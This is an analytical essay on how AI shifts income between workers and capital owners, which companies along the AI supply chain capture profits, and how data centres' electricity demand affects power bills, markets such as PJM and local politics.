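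About two-thirds of that last drop came in the second quarter, when the prices of these businesses' output rose at an annual rate of 7% and hourly pay at only 4%. Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. Over the year to the third quarter, hours rose by 0.2% and productivity grew by 2.1%, close to its average since 1947. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, hours would probably have fallen and productivity would have grown unusually fast. Roytburg also quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who thinks the productivity gains behind the record-low share mostly come from ordinary automation, investment and restraint in hiring.

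Companies attribute 208,000 layoffs to AI. If each of those workers had cost $100,000 a year and all that money now went to owners, the shift would be about $21 billion a year, or 0.07% of national income. AI may have shifted more income in other ways, for example by increasing the profits of the companies that sell it, but even ten times as much would be less than 1% of national income. AI's effect so far is probably small, though it could grow quickly if agents start to do a large share of office work.

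### Wages when machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with full automation. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can automate any job and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. Likely examples are producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. He calls other work supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without more of it. His suggested examples are hospitality, crafts, customer support and possibly academic economics.

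The number of people is fixed in the model, so they can do only so much bottleneck work. As the economy grows, it needs more than they can supply, and computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, each extra unit of compute adds the same amount to output. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what a unit of compute produces. People now matter to production because they save compute. If an hour of a nurse's work would take $30 worth of compute, the nurse earns $30 an hour, and still earns $30 when the economy is a hundred times larger. Supplementary jobs that computers leave to people pay less than the compute they would take, since otherwise it would be worth automating them.

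The labour share is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of human brains and Q is that of computers, so it tends to zero as Q grows. At the low end of Restrepo's range, a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so 8 billion people perform 8 × 10^24. He puts all existing computers at about 10^21, using a 2023 estimate. On those figures, Q would have to grow about 8,000-fold before the labour share fell to half. It would take less growth if software could do a person's work with fewer operations than a brain uses.

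Owners keep collecting income in this model because compute always has another valuable use. In a thought experiment that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones describes a world without such a use, where machines that can do everything are as plentiful as air. The machines would then be free too, and capital's share of income would fall to zero.

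In Restrepo's analysis, total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone where nobody uses AI and produced as they used to, they would generate at least their old wages. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its resources, so they must earn at least as much as before.

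The argument assumes that compute and people are the only scarce inputs. If production also requires land or energy, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails. The result also covers only the total, and he expects the transition to be rough for many workers if AI's abilities improve in sudden steps. If AI became able to do a group of workers' last remaining task, their pay would drop at once to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

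In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider Restrepo's conclusion that workers gain "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no AI or computers, but workers today would start from an economy that is already partly automated. From there, wages could fall if machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. They also think scarce materials could limit growth, and that people may keep paying for human athletes because they want to watch humans compete.

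Their other main objection concerns timing. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but somebody has to pay for it, and progress in conventional processors has slowed. They cite a study of computer vision that found people would remain cheaper than machines at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language models have become cheaper much faster than that, so a delay of decades is not a safe assumption for office work. But the objection still applies wherever automation requires expensive equipment or a lot of checking.

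### Whether wealth would concentrate without limit

If capital receives most of the income, who owns capital matters much more. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when σ is below 1, accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages, which limits the effect on inequality. They argue that full automation would remove this limit, and that Piketty's argument would then hold.

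The US is already very unequal. Its Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Shares in public companies would probably gain more, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to perhaps 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

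Differences in returns would then widen the gap. If one family has $10 million earning 7% a year, another has $1 million earning 5%, and both reinvest everything, the first goes from 10 times as rich to about 26 times as rich in 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning higher returns because they can buy into private companies that small savers cannot. They propose a worldwide progressive tax on capital.

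In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both the remedy and the endpoint. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but distinguishes a rise to 70% or 80% from a rise to 100%. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, the labour share reaches zero only if capital keeps growing forever. That requires each new machine to earn enough to cover its loss of value and still give savers the return they want. If savers want 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, each new machine must earn 33% a year, however many others already exist. Fast progress makes people easier to replace, but it also raises this required return by making chips obsolete sooner.

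This is a good objection to treating a zero labour share as inevitable, and it also applies to Restrepo's model, but it is a less convincing reason to expect growth in compute to stop. Chips lose value quickly largely because the same money soon buys better ones, so an investor who only replaces the dollars lost each year still ends up with more compute. Inequality could also become extreme long before the labour share reached zero. The richest tenth of US households own 93% of public shares, so even a capital share of 70% would make incomes far more unequal than today, unless ownership spread or governments redistributed a great deal.

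Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks the premises are unrealistic because they require people to stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves, and courts to enforce today's property claims indefinitely. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom he quotes, expects AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, to end up with the capital. Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be a problem in itself if everyone lived long and comfortably, though he accepts that great wealth can buy political power.

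Trammell and Patel say wages may be very high under full automation, and they do not predict that workers will become poor. But if their argument or Restrepo's is right, a person who owns no capital and whose work takes very little compute to replace could still lack a decent income.

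## Which companies and investors collect the gains

If AI moves income from wages to capital, some owners of capital will gain far more than others. In the autumn of 2026, AI chip makers were very profitable, while the two best-known independent developers of AI models were losing money. Following one dollar through the supply chain helps explain why.

### One dollar spent on Claude

Anthropic lost about 4 cents on each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which breaks down the accounts that Anthropic published before it sold shares to the public. For each dollar of revenue, the company spent about 15 cents on running models for paying customers, 40 cents on other compute, mostly for training and research, and about 49 cents on everything else, including salaries, marketing and resellers'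 fees.

The 55 cents for compute went to companies that own or lease out data centres and chips. Anthropic does not publish how much of it reached each chip company. If, for example, 30 cents paid for chips from the designer Nvidia, the company would have kept about 20 cents as operating profit, which is what remains of sales after running costs and research. If Nvidia paid 5 cents to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, TSMC would have kept about 3 cents as operating profit.

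| Company | Stage | Period | Operating profit per dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model developer | July–September 2026 | −$1.09 (adjusted) |
| Anthropic | Model developer | July–September 2026 | −$0.03 |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud provider | 2025 | about $0.35 (all cloud services) |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | August–October 2026 | $0.67 |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturer | July–September 2026 | $0.59 |

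An insurer gains if each dollar it spends on AI saves more than a dollar, but it may not keep the saving for long. If every insurer can process claims with the same model, competition will push premiums down and policyholders will get most of the benefit. An insurer with something its competitors lack, such as decades of its own claims records, could keep more. Customers seem to find Claude worth the money. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), a group of customers that had spent $100 a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026.

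### Whether a few developers will dominate

Training a model costs the same whether one company uses it or a million do, and running it costs comparatively little. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this cost structure could leave the market with very few developers. Suppose each leading developer must spend $20 billion a year on research and training, and keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for customer usage, reseller fees and marketing, as Anthropic did. Each then needs about $30 billion in annual sales to break even, so a market of $150 billion a year can support about five such companies. If that spending doubles and the market stays the same size, it can support only two. The market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

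They also compare AI with online platforms, where many competitors lost money for years until one or two took over and raised their profits. A social network becomes more useful as more of your friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT, so AI is less likely to end up with a single winner. But a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, which could widen its lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets this loop as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve the loop.

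So far, no developer has moved far ahead of the others. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI went to OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft. Within a year, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, although the two have counted revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*.

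OpenAI has been cutting prices to win back business customers, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, on revenue of $10 billion. Low prices explain only part of the loss. About 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so OpenAI also serves roughly a billion people who bring in no money beyond any advertising revenue.

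### Why falling prices have not meant thin margins

The price of any given AI ability is falling very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and estimates that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

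The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to about 5-fold a year after two years. They suggest that a developer can charge extra for something no other model can do, but only until competitors catch up and the technology improves.

Anthropic's accounts show that a developer can make a large margin on each sale. After paying the cost of serving customers, it kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Its costs probably fell faster than its prices, and customers kept moving to newer models that could do more. Anthropic also had more demand than its compute could serve, so it had little reason to cut prices further. When it made its models cheaper to use in September, it told investors that it had preserved its margins.

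A developer can keep this up only by constantly producing better models. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Selling last year's abilities at a high price is therefore almost impossible. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks that open models threaten the leading developers less than people suppose, because the leaders' own models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of ability. That is probably right for customers who want the newest abilities, but less so for those who were content with last year's. In either case, a developer's rent from a new model lasts only months, and the developer spends much of the 85 cents on research to earn the next one.

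Large customers also limit prices. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Many customers can leave whenever they like. Moving to another model takes some testing and rewriting, but much less work than replacing a bank's accounting system.

### Why chip and data-centre companies earn so much

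Cloud providers can charge a lot because developers compete for scarce capacity and have to book it years ahead. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the compute, so it bears much of the loss if demand for Claude disappoints. Its commitments to buy and lease total about $895 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due within 12 months is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for a year at the third-quarter rate.

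AI developers and their suppliers depend on each other. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips and buys from many suppliers, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms. From early 2027, Anthropic can cancel its largest contract for Nvidia chips, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. A cloud provider that has built data centres for one or two huge customers has a lot to lose if they leave.

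Amazon and Google can gain in several ways at once. They invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its Claude models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out. Korinek and Vipra warn that a company in this position could withhold compute from a competing developer. They also note that one company that makes the chip, rents it out and sells the model might charge customers less than separate companies would, because each separate company adds its own markup.

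Nvidia's net profit was $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Competitors need years to design a comparable chip, and programmers have built much of their software on CUDA, Nvidia's platform, so switching to another company's chips is expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres.

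That figure overstates Nvidia's hold on AI because it leaves out chips such as Google's TPUs, which do the same work but are not graphics processors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, stresses that market share alone does not prove market power, and that whether a company has such power can depend on how the market is defined. TPUs are becoming serious competition. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Nvidia still kept 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, though it expected 71 or 72 cents in the next quarter.

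Bargaining power can also shift to the suppliers of whichever part becomes scarce next. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Samsung, which makes memory chips, forecast a third-quarter operating profit almost nine times that of a year earlier.

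A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," an analyst says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TSMC kept 66.4 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, up from 59.5 a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) gives its operating margin as 58.7%. TSMC keeps less than Nvidia, although it is at least as hard to replace. This may be because it relies on a few very large customers and would rather keep them for decades than charge the most it can today.

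### Who owns the companies

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon or Google, and many pension savers own them through index funds. Until recently, almost none of these people could buy a stake in a leading independent developer. Anthropic was worth $183 billion when it raised money privately in September 2025. When it went public in November 2026, the offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. Some of the increase was new money from investors, but most of it went to people and institutions that already had a stake. OpenAI is still private and hopes to list in 2027.

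Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Many of the companies that profit when Anthropic buys compute therefore also gain when its value rises, and they could lose both sales and the value of their shares if the boom ends.

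Ordinary savers will own some of Anthropic through index funds. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that these funds will buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. That would be about 2% of the company, because Anthropic offered only a small part of its stock. Savers also own a little indirectly, through shares in Amazon and Google.

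Some pension funds and foreign governments invested earlier. The private investors in September 2025 included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar. Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians share in Nvidia's profits through their government. Foreign investors own most of TSMC. A country can receive income from AI without having an AI industry if it saved and invested beforehand.

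Owning shares in a company is different from controlling it. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, five times their economic stake, so public shareholders cannot outvote them. A trust elects four of the seven directors.

### How money becomes political influence

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that AI will do more harm in today's US than it would have in the 1950s, because wealth and political influence are already so concentrated. Rich people use their influence to obtain lower taxes and weaker competition policy, which make them richer. He acknowledges that AI might provoke a backlash strong enough to reverse this.

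Political influence costs AI companies and investors little compared with the profits at stake. Meta, one of the biggest corporate lobbyists in Washington, spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election campaigns cost more, and US law lets groups known as super PACs spend unlimited amounts on them if they do not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, an amount Nvidia earns in a little over four hours. The group supports candidates who favour light, uniform national rules for AI, and its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

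By early 2026, Meta had also committed about $65 million to state elections. AI companies were funding opposing sides, however. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

This money did not make AI popular with voters. The Korea Times writes that AI "arguably helped usher in a data-center-skeptic Democratic tsunami" in the November midterms. The result is weak evidence that the spending failed, since voters had many other concerns and Leading the Future backed candidates from both parties. A super PAC may also have most of its effect before anyone votes. In 2024, cryptocurrency companies spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of their industry, who lost a close race. The next year, Congress passed a cryptocurrency law with votes from both parties. Nobody knows how many legislators had Brown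 in mind, but the threat of spending could change a legislator's vote even if the money is never spent.

Governments also depend on AI companies as suppliers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and made an agreement with OpenAI. It could do this because it had another capable supplier, although it still planned to take six months to phase out Claude. If one company had been far ahead of the others, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms, use a worse model or try to force it to cooperate.

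## How data centres' demand for electricity shifts costs and leverage

AI companies get most of their electricity from grids that homes and other businesses also use. A new data centre can therefore raise or lower what its neighbours pay. It also gives leverage to whoever controls power plants, grid connections and building permits.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world consumed 28,600 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world consumption.

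The share is much higher in the US. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that data centres used 192 TWh there in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Data centres would then account for a third of the growth in US demand between 2024 and 2030.

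The IEA's US forecast, from early 2025, was only about 430 TWh for 2030, although the two groups use similar methods. Both estimate how many chips companies will install and how much power each will draw, and small changes in these assumptions change the result a lot. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their full power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh, while cutting chip shipments by 15% removes 71 TWh. Smith and colleagues also leave out possible shortages of grid power, whereas the IEA expects these to slow construction. If the grid can't connect all the chips that companies buy, their forecast of 649 TWh will be too high.

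A site that draws 1 gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An average US home uses roughly 10,500, so the site uses the same amount of electricity as about 830,000 homes. But a data centre described as "1-gigawatt" may have a grid connection of that size and draw less. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, partly because operators keep a lot of spare equipment. At that rate, the site would use the same amount as about 420,000 homes.

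### How a new data centre changes other people's bills

Suppose a 1-gigawatt data centre opens in a region that already uses 10 gigawatts. Its operator usually pays for the line and substation that only the data centre needs. The data centre may also overload lines further away, and the utility often spreads the cost of strengthening those lines over all its customers.

A new data centre can raise the price of electricity for everyone buying in the same wholesale market, because the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price paid to every plant. If a region previously needed only plants that cost $30 per megawatt-hour or less, and the data centre's demand requires one that costs $45, the price rises to $45 for everyone. A data centre using 1,000 megawatt-hours in that hour pays $45,000, while existing customers using 10,000 megawatt-hours together pay $150,000 more than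 before. Many suppliers buy power in advance at fixed prices, so the increase can take a year or more to reach household bills.

Regulators also have to divide the cost of the network, often according to how much electricity each group of customers uses when demand is highest. If a utility builds a $300 million line for a data centre that accounts for 10% of peak demand, this rule charges the data centre $30 million and everyone else $270 million. Another rule could charge the data centre the full $300 million because nobody else needed the line. The choice between these rules is as much political as technical, and it can affect households more than the amount of electricity the data centre uses.

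### What happened in the PJM auctions

Many grid operators also pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. The best-documented case is PJM, which operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve and holds an auction for enough capacity to cover both.

The price of a megawatt of capacity rose from $28.92 a day in the auction for 2024/25 to $269.92 in the next one, according to *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. For a home that needs 3 kilowatts at peak times, the supplier would pay about $32 a year for capacity at the first price and $296 at the second, an increase of $22 a month. New Jersey customers' bills rose by a similar amount, $22.67 to $28.02 a month, in June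 2025, and the regulator called capacity prices the main cause, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026).

In the July 2026 auction, the price hit a cap of $325. PJM (2026) valued the capacity it bought at $16.4 billion, although customers whose suppliers own plants or signed contracts beforehand don't pay the auction price. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard.

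Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total. The monitor calculates such figures by comparing the actual auction with one that leaves out data centres, including unbuilt ones. Bowring told Industrial Info Resources that all PJM customers bear this cost and the data centres do not. That is slightly overstated, since data centres also pay for the capacity they use. The estimate depends on treating data centres as the last users to arrive. When supply is this short, removing any other group of the same size would also have lowered the price. But data centres are the fastest-growing group, so it is reasonable to single them out.

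Of the 138,318 megawatts PJM bought in July, only 525 came from new plants and upgrades, even though high prices should lead companies to build. Lahvis and colleagues explain that the auction guarantees a price for just one year, while a new plant takes years to get permits and equipment and decades to pay off. Investors also worry that the expected data centres may never open or that PJM will change its rules again. Most of the money therefore goes to existing plants. If a plant was willing to stay open for $29 a day per megawatt and its costs haven't changed, almost all of the $325 it now receives above that is rent.

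### When new demand lowers rates

A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a customer that buys a lot of power day and night helps pay for lines and plants that would otherwise be partly idle. The IEA compares power grids to airlines, which can charge less per ticket on routes that are reliably full.

Whether this happens depends on how much the utility has to build and how much electricity the data centre uses. The table starts with a utility that sells 10 TWh a year and has to recover $1 billion in fixed costs, then adds a data centre with a 1-gigawatt connection.

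| Case | Fixed costs | Sales | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10.0 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| Adds $0.4 billion, runs at full load | $1.4 billion | 18.8 TWh | 7.5 cents |
| Adds $0.4 billion, runs at half load | $1.4 billion | 14.4 TWh | 9.7 cents |
| Adds $1.2 billion, runs at full load | $2.2 billion | 18.8 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| Adds $1.2 billion, runs at half load | $2.2 billion | 14.4 TWh | 15.3 cents |

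A region with spare power plants could be in the second row. PJM is closer to the last two rows, because it has run out of spare capacity and new plants are expensive. Data centres are only one reason US bills have risen. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) lists others, including the cost of modernising the grid and protecting it from storms and wildfires.

### Making data centres pay their own way

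Some utilities now have special tariffs that protect other customers from the cost if a data centre uses less power than it reserved. Ohio's regulator approved one in 2025 that makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. This also discourages developers from reserving power at several sites when they intend to build only one.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Bowring argues that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants, and PJM to hold separate auctions for data centres that don't.

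PJM instead proposed a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 megawatts from new plants, under contracts of up to 15 years. The Energy News Beat calculates that this could cost up to $20.8 billion over the 15 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission suspended the plan in September, largely because of how PJM wanted to divide the cost, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM would have charged each utility's area according to the area's expected growth in demand, but PJM's measure of growth might have missed some data centres. The US Department of Energy then urged the commission to make large users pay. This was apparently the department's first such filing in at least five years, according to Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026). If the AI boom ended before the contracts did, someone would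 still have to pay the plants' owners for the remaining years.

A data centre can also generate its own electricity. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt site next to a 900-megawatt generator. Under new federal rules, the site could buy guaranteed grid service for just the remaining 100 megawatts, and PJM, the grid operator, would plan lines and reserves for only that amount. This protects other customers if the generator is new. If the generator used to supply the grid, the grid loses 900 megawatts that somebody has to replace.

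On-site gas plants are also expensive, because each site needs its own backup. The IEA estimates that a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses. It thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants could be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the US.

### Who can make AI companies wait

For AI companies, delay usually costs more than electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt site running at full load would spend about $530 million a year on power. If the site and its chips cost $40 billion and last five years, each idle month wastes about $670 million, more than a year's electricity. The company would therefore pay double for power to get it a few months earlier. The loss is smaller if it can use the chips elsewhere in the meantime.

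This gives leverage to anyone who can shorten the wait. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. The IEA also found that AI had not raised the share prices of energy companies in general. Investors linked it mainly to makers of turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some start-ups. This concentration makes sense, because most places have plenty of electricity but are short of the equipment to deliver more of it quickly.

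Utilities control grid connections but can't sell them to the highest bidder, since regulators set their prices. They gain mainly by building more, because they earn a regulated return on what they invest. Voters can object to this. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's utilities, after the main power company had raised bills six times in two years. The company was proposing to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, mostly for data centres.

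Landowners gain if their sites already have power and permits. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) predicts that new local restrictions will make such sites more valuable because they will face less competition. Opposition to data centres may therefore benefit the owners of existing ones.

### The votes of November 2026

Local authorities can refuse permission to build, and in 2026 voters began to make that decision themselves. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) calls the country's first referendum against data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November. Voters favoured restrictions in 40 of them.

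Most of these measures restricted data centres without banning them. Many capped power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which would rule out any large AI site. Others imposed a pause, for example of 180 days, or required public approval. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard did vote for bans, with 76% and 77% in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The only measure to fail was in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

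Money seems to have made little difference. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group has an interest in a high figure, but losing 40 out of 41 would be remarkable even with a much smaller advantage.

The votes may not slow AI down. Before the election, US communities had enacted more than 300 local bans, but these had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48% in the first half of 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). An analyst quoted there expects developers to move projects elsewhere. A town has little bargaining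 power when a developer can build in another town an hour away.

A town can't protect its residents from higher bills by banning data centres. Ohio and Virginia both belong to PJM, a regional electricity market, so a household in Ohio may pay more for capacity because of a data centre in Virginia.

A wider moratorium would prevent companies from simply building in a neighbouring area. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national one in December 2025, and some states have considered their own. Companies could still build in other states under a state moratorium, or abroad under a national one, though probably more slowly and at a higher cost. Supporters of a pause argue that regulators need time to decide who pays for new power plants and lines, while opponents argue that it would also stop projects that bring their own power or use spare capacity, including some that would lower other people's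 bills.

### Whether anyone can stop AI as miners stopped coal

Voters can block new data centres, but they can't easily shut down those already running. Coal miners were once able to shut down industry, and Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, argues that this helped workers win the vote and the welfare state. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries ran on coal that travelled from a few coalfields along a few railways and canals. When miners, railway workers and dockers stopped work together, factories, trains and power stations ran out of fuel. A wave of coal strikes in 1889 led the German emperor to support labour reforms. Mitchell believes that owners and politicians elsewhere accepted welfare and universal suffrage partly to weaken movements that could cut off the coal supply.

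He argues that oil then took much of this power away. Producing the same amount of energy from oil takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. If a strike stops one oilfield, tankers can load at another. After the Second World War, US planners helped western Europe switch from coal to oil, partly to weaken its miners.

Coal was probably not essential to this process. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) presents evidence that European governments between 1820 and 1938 extended the vote in response to the threat of revolution, which grew when there was unrest in neighbouring countries. Finland mined no coal, yet it adopted universal suffrage in 1906 after a general strike. Mitchell's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why some strikes were so effective than of democracy in general.

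In this respect, data centres resemble oilfields. Even a very large one needs only a few hundred permanent staff, and if they walked out, its owner could send users' requests to another site with spare capacity in a fraction of a second. Workers at power plants and grid operators could do more damage, but they would also cut off homes and hospitals, so their strike would be hard to justify and a government could easily ban it.

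The closest parallel so far comes from memory-chip factories. In May 2026, about 48,000 Samsung workers in South Korea threatened an 18-day strike during a severe shortage of memory for AI. Hours before the strike was due to begin, Samsung agreed to remove a cap on bonuses and set aside 10.5% of profits for bonuses in its chip division (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*). The unions had asked for 15%. Some employees stood to receive about $400,000.

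However, these workers probably could not have stopped production. One analyst expected the strike to reduce the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of memory chip, by 3–4%, according to Reuters' *Samsung Workers Plan Major Strike Over Bonuses* (2026). The research firm TrendForce expected no loss of memory production because the factories are so automated, as AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026) reports. A court had also ordered essential staff to keep working. Samsung may have given way for other reasons, such as government pressure and the risk of losing engineers to its rival SK Hynix, which was already paying much larger bonuses.

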